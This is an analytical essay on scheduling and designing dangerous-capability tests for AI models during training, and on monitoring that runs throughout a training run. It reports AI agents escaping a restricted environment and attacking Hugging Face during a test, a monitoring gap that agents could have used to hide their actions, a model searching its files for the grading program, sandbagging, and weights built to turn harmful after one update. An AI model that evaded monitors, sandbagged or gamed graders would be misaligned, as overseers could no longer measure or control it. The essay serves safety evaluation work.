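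OpenAI has mostly tied its checks to decisions instead of intervals. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a system with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, so OpenAI has to recognise a Critical capability before training ends. OpenAI also describes scalable evaluations that allow more frequent testing, since it can now improve models without major new training runs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

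OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Under it, risk assessment "may take place throughout a model’s lifecycle", and models undergo a set of evaluations before deployment, but the part on risk analysis gives no interval for tests during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to put this into practice. This requirement would give developers a reason to test before each run, but an ability could still appear and fade during a run.

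### Frequent tests or thorough ones

Anthropic lengthened the interval in 2024 because, according to its policy, the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

If a developer can collect only a fixed number of answers, larger tests mean fewer tests. Suppose an ability applies to 1% of questions, always succeeds on those, and lasts for one doubling of training compute. The table compares three ways of dividing the same number of answers among tests, with new questions in each test.

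| Compute grows between tests by | Questions per test | Tests while the ability lasts | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 300 | none or one, equally likely | 48% |
| 2 times | 150 | one | 78% |
| 1.41 times | 75 | two | 78% |

Halving the size of the test and running it twice as often helps at first, because at least one test then always takes place while the ability is present. Beyond that, smaller and more frequent tests can give an earlier warning, but they don't improve the overall chance of detecting the ability, because the developer still asks about 150 questions while it lasts.

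This comparison leaves out the work needed to set up each test, whatever its size. If experts need weeks to find good prompts and build tools for every new checkpoint, four small tests take far more work than one large one and may elicit less from the model. Anthropic's experience suggests that this setup work is substantial. Experts could reduce it by preparing the questions and tools once and having a program rerun them on later checkpoints, although methods that worked on one checkpoint might not suit the next.

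### Whether crude abilities come early enough

The formula for abilities that fade also applies to an ability that keeps improving, if R is instead the growth in compute between the first version of the ability that a test could detect and the first dangerous version. The argument for broad testing needs at least one test to fall between the two.

Barnett and Thiergart describe how developers try to prevent harm from future models. Developers identify a threat, such as a major cyberattack, and choose *precursor* abilities that they expect to appear before a model could carry it out. For example, a model can probably write basic programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden backdoor. Developers then test for the precursors and, if they find any, stop development or deployment until they have taken sufficient precautions.

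This approach assumes that a model must gain the precursor before the dangerous ability, and that the gap between them is long enough to give developers enough warning. According to Barnett and Thiergart, nobody can currently justify either assumption. A model could reach the dangerous ability without the precursor, by a route that the testers didn't foresee. The gap could also be too short, or there could be no gap if both abilities depend on the same underlying change in the model. Developers have no method for predicting how long the gap will be.

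Pythia-6.9B built up its arithmetic gradually from step 23,000 to step 143,000, a roughly sixfold increase. A developer who tested each time the step count quadrupled would have had at least one chance to see it partly formed. Smaller Pythia models, however, learned to continue a repeated sequence between two neighbouring checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart. If that happens around step 10,000, R is at most about 1.1, and the same schedule would have at most about a 7% chance of including a test during the change.

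The assumption therefore seems most reasonable for long tasks that need many separate skills, because a model is unlikely to learn all of them at once. It is weaker when a model lacks only one skill, which brief fine-tuning could supply.

A warning also has to arrive early enough for the developer to act on it. If training continues during testing and compute grows by a factor d before the result is ready, the useful gap shrinks from a factor of R to R/d. The chance of a timely warning then falls to ln(R/d) / ln g. With g = 4, R = 2 and a delay in which compute grows by 20%, the chance is 37% instead of 50%. A timely warning is certain only if g is no more than R/d and the test succeeds.

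Anthropic's original policy allowed for this with a safety buffer: a model that passed its tests had to be at least a factor of six in scale below one that would reach a dangerous threshold. With tests at every fourfold increase in scale, a model would still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold at its next test. The company later acknowledged that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict buffers with its methods. It relied instead on rough predictions and observations, and considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. It dropped the sixfold figure in the 2024 revision.

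Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state such assumptions and justify them to outside experts. If the justification for a high-risk system was inadequate, its development would stop. This standard is demanding because, by their own account, several of the assumptions cannot yet be justified. They still support testing without a justification because the results are informative, but they don't support using those results to argue that a model is safe.

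### More tests near the frontier

*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposes testing more often as a model approaches the performance of the best existing model. A developer using new algorithms or data would first train with much less compute than the best existing model had used, then pause and test. If the new model was already much better, training would stop. Otherwise it would continue, with shorter and shorter intervals between tests.

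Hillebrandt suggests shortening the intervals exponentially after 10²² calculations. Such a schedule needs a minimum interval. Without one, if compute grows fourfold in the first interval and each later interval is half as long on a logarithmic scale, compute grows between tests by factors of 4, 2, 1.41, 1.19 and so on. The product of these factors never reaches 16, so the developer would have to run infinitely many tests before compute reached 16 times its starting value.

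The proposal puts most of the tests where experience with earlier models is least useful. But an unusual ability can also appear in a model that is still behind the frontier on average scores. Differences between random seeds can cause this, as can a fine-tuning stage that improves one skill much more than the rest. A developer would therefore need to test some models well below the frontier, and run extra tests whenever the data or the reward changes.

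Hillebrandt also wants training to stop automatically if a test shows a sudden jump. With many skills and checkpoints, some jumps will occur by chance. Testing 20 skills at 20 checkpoints involves 400 comparisons. If each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a run where nothing unusual happens will produce about 20 false alarms. Hillebrandt proposes a statistical correction for this. A simple one divides the 5% by 400, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below 5% but means that a jump has to be about twice as large to count. This makes the faint first signs of a crude ability harder to detect. A developer could instead treat a jump as a reason to run a larger test, and stop training only if that test confirms it.

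### Reversed trends and internal signs

Some measurements take little enough compute to repeat at every checkpoint. One is the log-probability of a chosen answer, which the developer can calculate without sampling any answers. It can also rise steadily while the answer is still far too unlikely to appear in the model's test outputs.

Safety researchers have suggested comparing how much probability models of increasing size give to a dangerous answer. If the probability rises steadily and then suddenly drops, the model where it drops may have started to conceal what it can do. A developer could look for the same pattern across the checkpoints of one training run.

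A reversal can also have harmless causes. Pythia's predictions on artificial text got worse for a time and then improved again. Training a model to refuse harmful requests lowers the probability of harmful answers by design. A model may also learn to phrase the same content differently, which makes the original wording less likely. A reversal is therefore weak evidence of concealment, but it is a good reason to test the checkpoint before it and to try harder to elicit the ability from the checkpoint after it.

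In the experiment with invented facts, sentences stating the forgotten facts kept much of their gain in log-likelihood. So if the log-likelihood of a dangerous answer falls but stays well above its starting value, the developer has reason to suspect that the model still has some of the knowledge.

A steady trend can't rule out a sudden change, either, such as the jump in the repeated-sequence task. Choosing an answer to measure is also hard for a skill such as breaking into a computer system, because many different attacks can work. Measuring one known attack would reveal little about a model learning a different one.

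Internal measures like those from the grokking experiments could help detect abilities that don't yet show in a model's answers, but researchers had to analyse a finished network before they could define those measures. A developer who wanted early warning of a dangerous ability would need to analyse an earlier model that had it, and the warning would work only if the new model built the ability in a similar way. Different training runs can learn different rules, so a low reading might only mean that the new model uses another method.

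### What frequent testing costs

Anthropic's original policy set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. If each test uses 1% of the compute that training has used so far, the early tests are cheap, and all the tests together add

1% / (1 − 1/g)

to the total for the run. That is 1.3% with fourfold intervals, 2% if compute doubles between tests, 3% if it grows by half, and 11% if it grows by a tenth. On this estimate, going from fourfold to twofold intervals adds less than one percentage point and doubles the chance of testing for any ability that lasts while compute doubles or less.

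This estimate covers only compute. Testers also need time to examine results, and a developer who pauses training while they do so leaves expensive computers idle. Some tasks also take more compute to test, and 1% may not be enough to run the number of hour-long cyberattack attempts needed to detect a crude ability. For these tasks, a developer could test the separate steps often with short tests, and run the full task only when the short tests show progress.

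OpenAI has accepted a much larger compute overhead for a different kind of check. Its new monitoring adds about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how it works. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and AI agents investigate suspicious cases and decide whether to alert a person. OpenAI applies this monitoring to all its frontier reinforcement learning runs.

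Monitoring avoids the timing problem because it continues throughout the run. In the September incident, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it built the new safeguards.

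The Straits Times reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, also found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Even perfect monitoring would show only what a model does on its training tasks. A model that could design a dangerous weapon may never do so if no task calls for it. Testers can ask for the skill directly, but only at the checkpoints they choose to test. A developer therefore needs both continuous monitoring for actions that could do harm during training and tests for abilities that the training tasks don't bring out. Tests should be most frequent when the model is changing fastest, particularly during reinforcement learning, when a schedule based on total compute may not require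 any.

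## When tests of inputs and outputs miss an ability

Even a large test at the right checkpoint misses an ability that the model doesn't show. Ordinary prompts don't elicit some abilities, as with the image generator that could already draw small blue circles. A model might also hide an ability on purpose. Supporters of broad testing reply that hiding things is a skill too, so a model's first attempts at it should be crude and easy to notice.

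### Why early deception might be easy to notice

In a letter to his readers, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng expects AI systems to learn deception as gradually as children do, which would leave plenty of time to stop it as long as people keep testing. He describes a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter hid in a closet and told her three-year-old brother to say she was in the bathroom. Ng overheard her loud whisper, and the boy overacted. Ng relies partly on Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that many sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring.

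A model that hides an ability has to do so on every test, because a single slip can reveal it. A few hundred independent tests would probably catch even a model that slips only 1% of the time. The model must also be good at recognising tests, working out which answers would worry the testers, giving believable wrong answers and keeping all of this out of its visible reasoning. A model that had learned only some of these skills would show signs of hiding the ability.

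Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes another difficulty for a model that sandbags. If it underperforms only on the few tasks that matter most, its results look odd compared with those on similar tasks. If it underperforms on many tasks, engineers trying to improve the model will probably train this behavior away. Sandbagging is harder to detect on unusual skills, because nobody knows what score to expect.

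There is also some evidence that bad behaviour can have a milder precursor. Researchers fine-tuned a language model on medical data and tested it every two training steps. Invented facts appeared 18 to 22 checkpoints, or about 40 steps, before malicious answers did. A tester with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would probably have missed this warning.

### Why there may be no clumsy stage

The children Ng studied were working out how to deceive someone. A language model learns from text that contains many successful lies, in novels, court reports and accounts of fraud, as well as discussions of how an AI system might deceive its testers. It could therefore produce a convincing lie as soon as it can write convincing text. It would still have gone through a clumsy stage, but early in pre-training, when it wrote everything badly and nobody could have distinguished its failed lies from the rest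 of its writing.

This objection explains how a model could learn what deception looks like better than it explains how the model could use deception well. A model that can write a fraudster's dialogue may still be unable to tell when a lie would help it pass a test. It would have to lie in the right situations and no others, and it could easily be bad at that even if each lie were well made.

Another problem is that developers train against the faults they notice. Suppose a model has 90 obvious faults and 10 subtle ones, testers notice 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones, and training removes every fault they notice. The model is much better with only nine of each left, but half of its faults are now subtle, up from a tenth, so a clean result on the next test is less reassuring than it looks.

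Redwood Research has pointed out a gap in this reasoning. If developers correct every fault they see, a model can drift only into faults that stay hidden, and those are a narrow target. The example above doesn't explain why training would move towards them, since it only filters faults that already exist. A possible explanation is that when training penalises the visible form of a behaviour, hiding the behaviour lowers the loss as much as dropping it, so gradient descent may take whichever change is closer.

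An ability can also appear after testing has stopped, when a customer fine-tunes the model or gives it better tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) adds that a model may have most of the skills for a dangerous task and pick up the missing one from material in its prompt. Ng's argument depends on continued monitoring, so in principle it allows for abilities that appear late, but a developer can't monitor a copy of the model that runs on someone else's computer.

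Finally, testers can overlook an ability that a model displays openly if none of their tests requires it. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, was using the base version of GPT-4 as a writing assistant when it identified him from what he was writing. A test that gives a chat model fixed tasks would be unlikely to reveal this skill, though a single anecdote doesn't show how often the model could do it.

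### What each kind of test assumes

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger sorted evaluations by what a tester has to assume to trust them. Redwood Research wrote an analysis partly in reply.

| Kind of test | What the tester assumes |
|---|---|
| Prompting the model | It doesn't change its answers when it recognises a test |
| Reinforcement learning on the task | It doesn't avoid trying the behaviour that training would reward |
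| Fine-tuning on demonstrations of the task | It doesn't interfere with its own training |
| Examining how the model works inside | Hubinger left this open |

Hubinger considered the first assumption too risky for advanced models, because a plain test does not penalise wrong answers. A model that recognises the test can give any answer. In fine-tuning, by contrast, every failure on the training examples raises the loss or lowers the reward, and the resulting update pushes the model towards success.

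A simple case shows how strongly training pushes a model toward correct answers. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is an internal score. When the model trains on demonstrations, the loss is −ln p, which falls at a rate of 1 − p as z rises. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the expected reward is p, which rises at a rate of p(1 − p).

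| Probability of a correct answer | Push from demonstrations | Push from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Fine-tuning on demonstrations changes a model most when the model almost never gives the right answer, whatever the reason. Reinforcement learning changes it very little in that case, because it can reward only what the model tries. At a pass rate of 0.0001, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 attempts will include no success to reward. A model that avoided the right answer on purpose would produce the same result as one that rarely found it. Testers can often solve this problem by fine-tuning on a few weak demonstrations first, then using reinforcement learning to improve on them.

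Hubinger thought fine-tuning on demonstrations was the most trustworthy of the behavioural methods. To resist it, a model would have to predict how each update would change its weights and act to prevent the change. He expected models to be unable to do this until they were well beyond human ability in general.

But reinforcement learning can find a way of doing the task that no person would demonstrate. In the arcade game Q*bert, a learning algorithm found a bug that gives huge scores. Reinforcement learning might find the bug, whereas a model fine-tuned on recordings of expert players would need many difficult skills to score as well, and could fail to learn them.

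Both kinds of fine-tuning measure what a model can do once someone trains it to, so they are poor tests of what it does by default. They suit a tester who wants to know whether a dangerous ability exists. But fine-tuning can also teach the ability being tested, just as the no-carry addition model could learn to carry during the test. Redwood Research suggests that a few examples should usually be enough to remove deliberate underperformance, because "don't underperform" is a simple rule, much as a few examples are enough to remove a model's refusals. If a skill appears after 20 examples, the model probably had most of it already, but if it takes 20,000, the tester can't tell whether the model already had the skill or learned it during fine-tuning.

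### How elicitation falls short

The same weights can give very different results with different scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around the model. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. It succeeded on 5% of the problems in the original benchmark. When other researchers changed the scaffolding, it succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on all of them when it could try several times. A tester who stopped after the first result would have reported a crude ability at best. GPT-4 Turbo is now old, and Barnett and Thiergart thought that newer models might depend less on scaffolding, but they called this very uncertain.

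Fine-tuning can leave a gap like this as well. Hubinger worried mainly about models that resist training, but Redwood Research expects more ordinary failures.

Training can fail to bring out an ability when there are too few examples. If an expert needs a week to demonstrate a single attack, the developer may be able to collect only a handful of demonstrations, and the model may not learn enough from them. Dangerous tasks are also few and unlike one another. Suppose a tester has ten, trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half, so training never directly corrects the underperformance.

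Demonstrations can also teach the wrong method. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to copy people would give up a strategy that suits it and might do worse than it could have without the training. The problem is worse where models already outperform the people who write the demonstrations. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that discovers a new type of security flaw, for which no training examples can exist.

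Rare failures also have little effect on the training loss. If a model underperforms on one task in 1,000 and this raises the loss on that task by 5, the average loss rises by 0.005. Training may never correct the underperformance, even though that task could be the dangerous one.

Lastly, gradient descent may not be able to bring out an ability that it didn't directly create. Redwood Research imagines a model that is trained to learn from its own experience over several days of work and turns out to be able to do so over a month. Nobody trained the month-long ability directly, and for some model designs nobody may know how to. In those cases, fine-tuning couldn't force the model to show it.

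Fine-tuning may still work in most cases, and Redwood Research calls its effectiveness a messy empirical question. A developer can investigate it by training a model to hide a known ability, then checking whether fine-tuning brings that ability back. If it does so in several models that hide abilities in different ways, that is good evidence that it would work on others. The main weakness of this test is that developers deliberately trained all of these models to underperform, and a model that came to underperform in some other way might respond differently. The test also can't cover an ability that nobody has managed to bring out.

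### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed each model 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether its purpose was to get useful work done or to measure performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

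The researchers report the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three families with closed weights the newest model did best. Google's result rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

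Some of this performance has little to do with recognising tests. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of those from real use, and the rest showed agents using tools. A rule that called every chat a test would score about 0.60. The results also depended on which model had written a transcript. All the judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's real conversations as least like tests. The researchers also asked about tests directly, so the figures don't show how often a model would consider the possibility unprompted.

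A model's written reasoning gives some idea of whether it suspects it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes results from the testing organisation Apollo Research, including joint work with OpenAI. In about 1% or 2% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned that it might be in a test. For an experimental model, the rate was 2% at an early checkpoint of a reinforcement learning run and 20.6% at a late one. The late checkpoint also regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. The rate also rose in a much smaller run, even though the researchers had removed examples that mentioned testing from the early training data.

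Results from 2026 vary widely. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* puts the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 10% to 15% in behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models, and *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost none in most models with public weights. The tests differed, so these figures can't be combined into a trend. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, the rate jumped between the base model and step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, perhaps partly because base models seldom comment on their situation at all.

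A low rate of mentioning tests doesn't prove that a model is unaware of them, either. Li and colleagues note that models without a reasoning stage mention tests less than 1% of the time but don't obviously behave as if they were unaware. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos changed its behaviour in tests with no sign of this in its written reasoning.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a tester only if it changes what the model does. In the Apollo and OpenAI experiments, the model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers removed remarks about testing from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted such remarks. The effect was clear but partial. Other researchers ran similar experiments on eight models with public weights, using four sets of questions about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics. When they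 inserted a remark about testing a third of the way through the reasoning, the answers hardly changed. When they inserted it at the start, answers on political questions moved 11 percentage points towards neutrality. The models may therefore have settled on an answer early and mentioned the test afterwards. On the safety questions, the models gave few harmful answers to begin with, so the remark could not have reduced the number much.

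*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that may reconcile these results. That research found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently, so a model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

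Nearly all these experiments measured how models choose to behave, such as whether they refuse or mislead, so they are much weaker evidence about ability tests. On those tests, a model that recognizes it is being evaluated could lower its score by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), or raise it by finding the grading program and working out what it rewards.

If a model hid an ability whenever it recognised a test, the number of questions needed to find the ability would depend on whether the model recognised each test independently. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests, independently of one another, and the ability has a coverage of 1%. The effective coverage falls to 0.1%, so the tester needs about ten times as many questions, which is laborious but possible. If all the questions share a feature that identifies them as tests, such as the same unusual instructions, the model may recognise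 every one, and adding more of them will not help. Testers therefore gain more from varied and realistic settings than from extra questions in one setting. Hobbhahn reports that making tests believable now takes Apollo much longer, partly because models have false beliefs about things such as the current date. He also worries that any remedy might make models' awareness of being tested harder to see without reducing it.

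### What one more training step can change

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still behave very differently after one more step of training.

The idea behind the proof works even for a network with two weights, whose output is w2·w1·x. The output equals the input when w1 = 1 and w2 = 1, and also when w1 = 10 and w2 = 0.1, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the two networks. Suppose we train each network for one step on a single example with input 1 and correct answer 2, using a squared-error loss of ½(output − 2)² and a learning rate of 0.1. Each weight changes in proportion to the other weight in its network.

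| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Output for an input of 1, before | 1 | 1 |
| w1 after the step | 1.1 | 10.01 |
| w2 after the step | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Output for an input of 1, after | 1.21 | 11.01 |

With only two weights, the step scales every output by the same amount. In a wider network, it can change different outputs by different amounts. Bakman and colleagues showed that someone can change such a network's weights without changing its outputs, so that one step on harmless data makes it give a chosen forbidden answer to a chosen input. A hidden layer of h units can store up to h − 1 such answers. So no test of inputs and outputs, however large, can guarantee how a model will behave after an update.

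The researchers then built language models with this property, using Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model both to behave well with its current weights and to behave badly after one step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows results for the Llama model after one step on different data. The private facts are about invented authors, and the researchers trained the model to withhold them before the step and reveal them after it.

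| Data used for the one step | Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | Correct trivia answers | Score for revealing private facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 95% | 55% | 0 |
| The same Alpaca examples | 9% | 6% | 1 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 9% | 8% | 1 |
| Dolly, another set of instructions | 22% | 53% | 1 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 92% | 55% | 0 |

The ordinary Llama model hardly changed under any of these updates. The altered Mistral model collapsed in much the same way after an Alpaca step, but a GSM8K step affected it far less. So the hidden behaviour appeared only when the new data resembled the data the researchers had planned for. It also depended on step size. The researchers could build such models for learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001, but not 0.00001. A shorter summary by Bakman and colleagues reports that the failure persisted over hundreds of further steps.

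The private facts are the closest of these cases to a hidden ability. Before the update, the model gave no correct answers to ordinary questions about them, so a tester would have concluded that it didn't know them. The refusals differ because refusing is only a default behaviour.

Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained their models to show a particular behaviour after a particular update, and they don't claim that ordinary training produces such models. Their theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent tends to find them. Their language models also weren't exact copies of safe ones, so a broad enough test might have found a difference. They reply that a builder could make the model pass any fixed benchmark by adding it to the training data. The builder would have to know the benchmark to do this, which is a reason to keep some test questions secret.

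Milder versions occur without anyone planning them. Bakman and colleagues cite research in which overtraining on ten harmless examples undid a model's refusals, and other work in which fine-tuning on related material brought back information that a model had supposedly unlearned. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. With 10% bad advice, the model's internal activity had already shifted 45% as far as it did with bad advice alone, but judges found a meaningful share of bad answers only when all the advice was bad. Tests of the answers missed a change that had already begun, although a shift in internal activity isn't itself an ability.

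Testers should test a model again after any update, and should also try some updates on purpose, as fine-tuning for elicitation already does. The choice of data matters because, as the GSM8K row shows, a tester who tried one step on maths problems alone would have found nothing wrong.

### When a failed test is informative

Barnett and Thiergart distinguish between lower and upper bounds on what a model can do. If a model breaks into a system, that success sets a lower bound on its ability. Testers can't infer an upper bound from a failure, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether they elicited the model's full ability. Better scaffolding might turn the failure into a success, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo.

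Redwood Research, by contrast, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound. But this bound applies only to a particular deployment, with a fixed model, fixed tools and known users, and only if the elicitation was good enough, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Barnett and Thiergart accept a similar bound for misuse by people, where a developer only has to find everything an attacker could get the model to do, rather than everything it could ever do.

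If testers can't bring out a dangerous ability, that suggests attackers can't either only if the testers are better at elicitation. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, the ability to fine-tune it, and more staff. Redwood Research imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for the few individual terrorists who might try to use a model. Testers have much less of an advantage over a government, and they can't rely on one if the weights are public or stolen, because attackers can then use the same methods. Barnett and Thiergart thought that testers could probably outperform amateurs, but that current evaluations were still very likely to overlook important threats or fail to bring out everything a model can do. They don't think this argument extends to a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no person managed to bring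 out.

How much a failure should reassure a tester depends on the chance that the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it. Call this chance s. For a tester who starts out 50% sure that the ability is there, the probability after a failed test is

(1 − s) / (2 − s)

Suppose a tester thinks a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it, and the model then fails every question on a test. If the elicitation method certainly works, and the test has enough questions to give a model with the ability a 95% chance of at least one success, the probability that the model has the ability falls to 5%. If the method has only a 60% chance of reaching the ability, the chance of a success is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, and the probability that the model has the ability is still 30%. Unlimited questions would lower it only to 29%. Beyond a certain test size, a tester therefore learns more by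 improving the elicitation than by adding questions.

Testers can't calculate the 60% exactly, but they can find evidence about it. The best evidence is that the same method worked on a model known to have the ability, either because researchers trained it to hide the ability or because an earlier checkpoint showed it. Failures by several independent teams using different methods are also better evidence than repeated failures by one team using its own. If there are signs that the model recognised the test, a failure to find the ability is weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Anthropic acknowledges a similar uncertainty about its own audits, where the results for different models may differ partly because the auditors didn't find the set-up most likely to bring out a failure in some of them.

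A negative result also applies only to the weights tested and the tools and elicitation methods available at the time, so the test needs repeating when any of these change. Redwood Research recommends rerunning the tests as methods improve, which works as long as the developer controls the model and can restrict its use. If the weights are already public, a later test can still reveal a dangerous ability, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.
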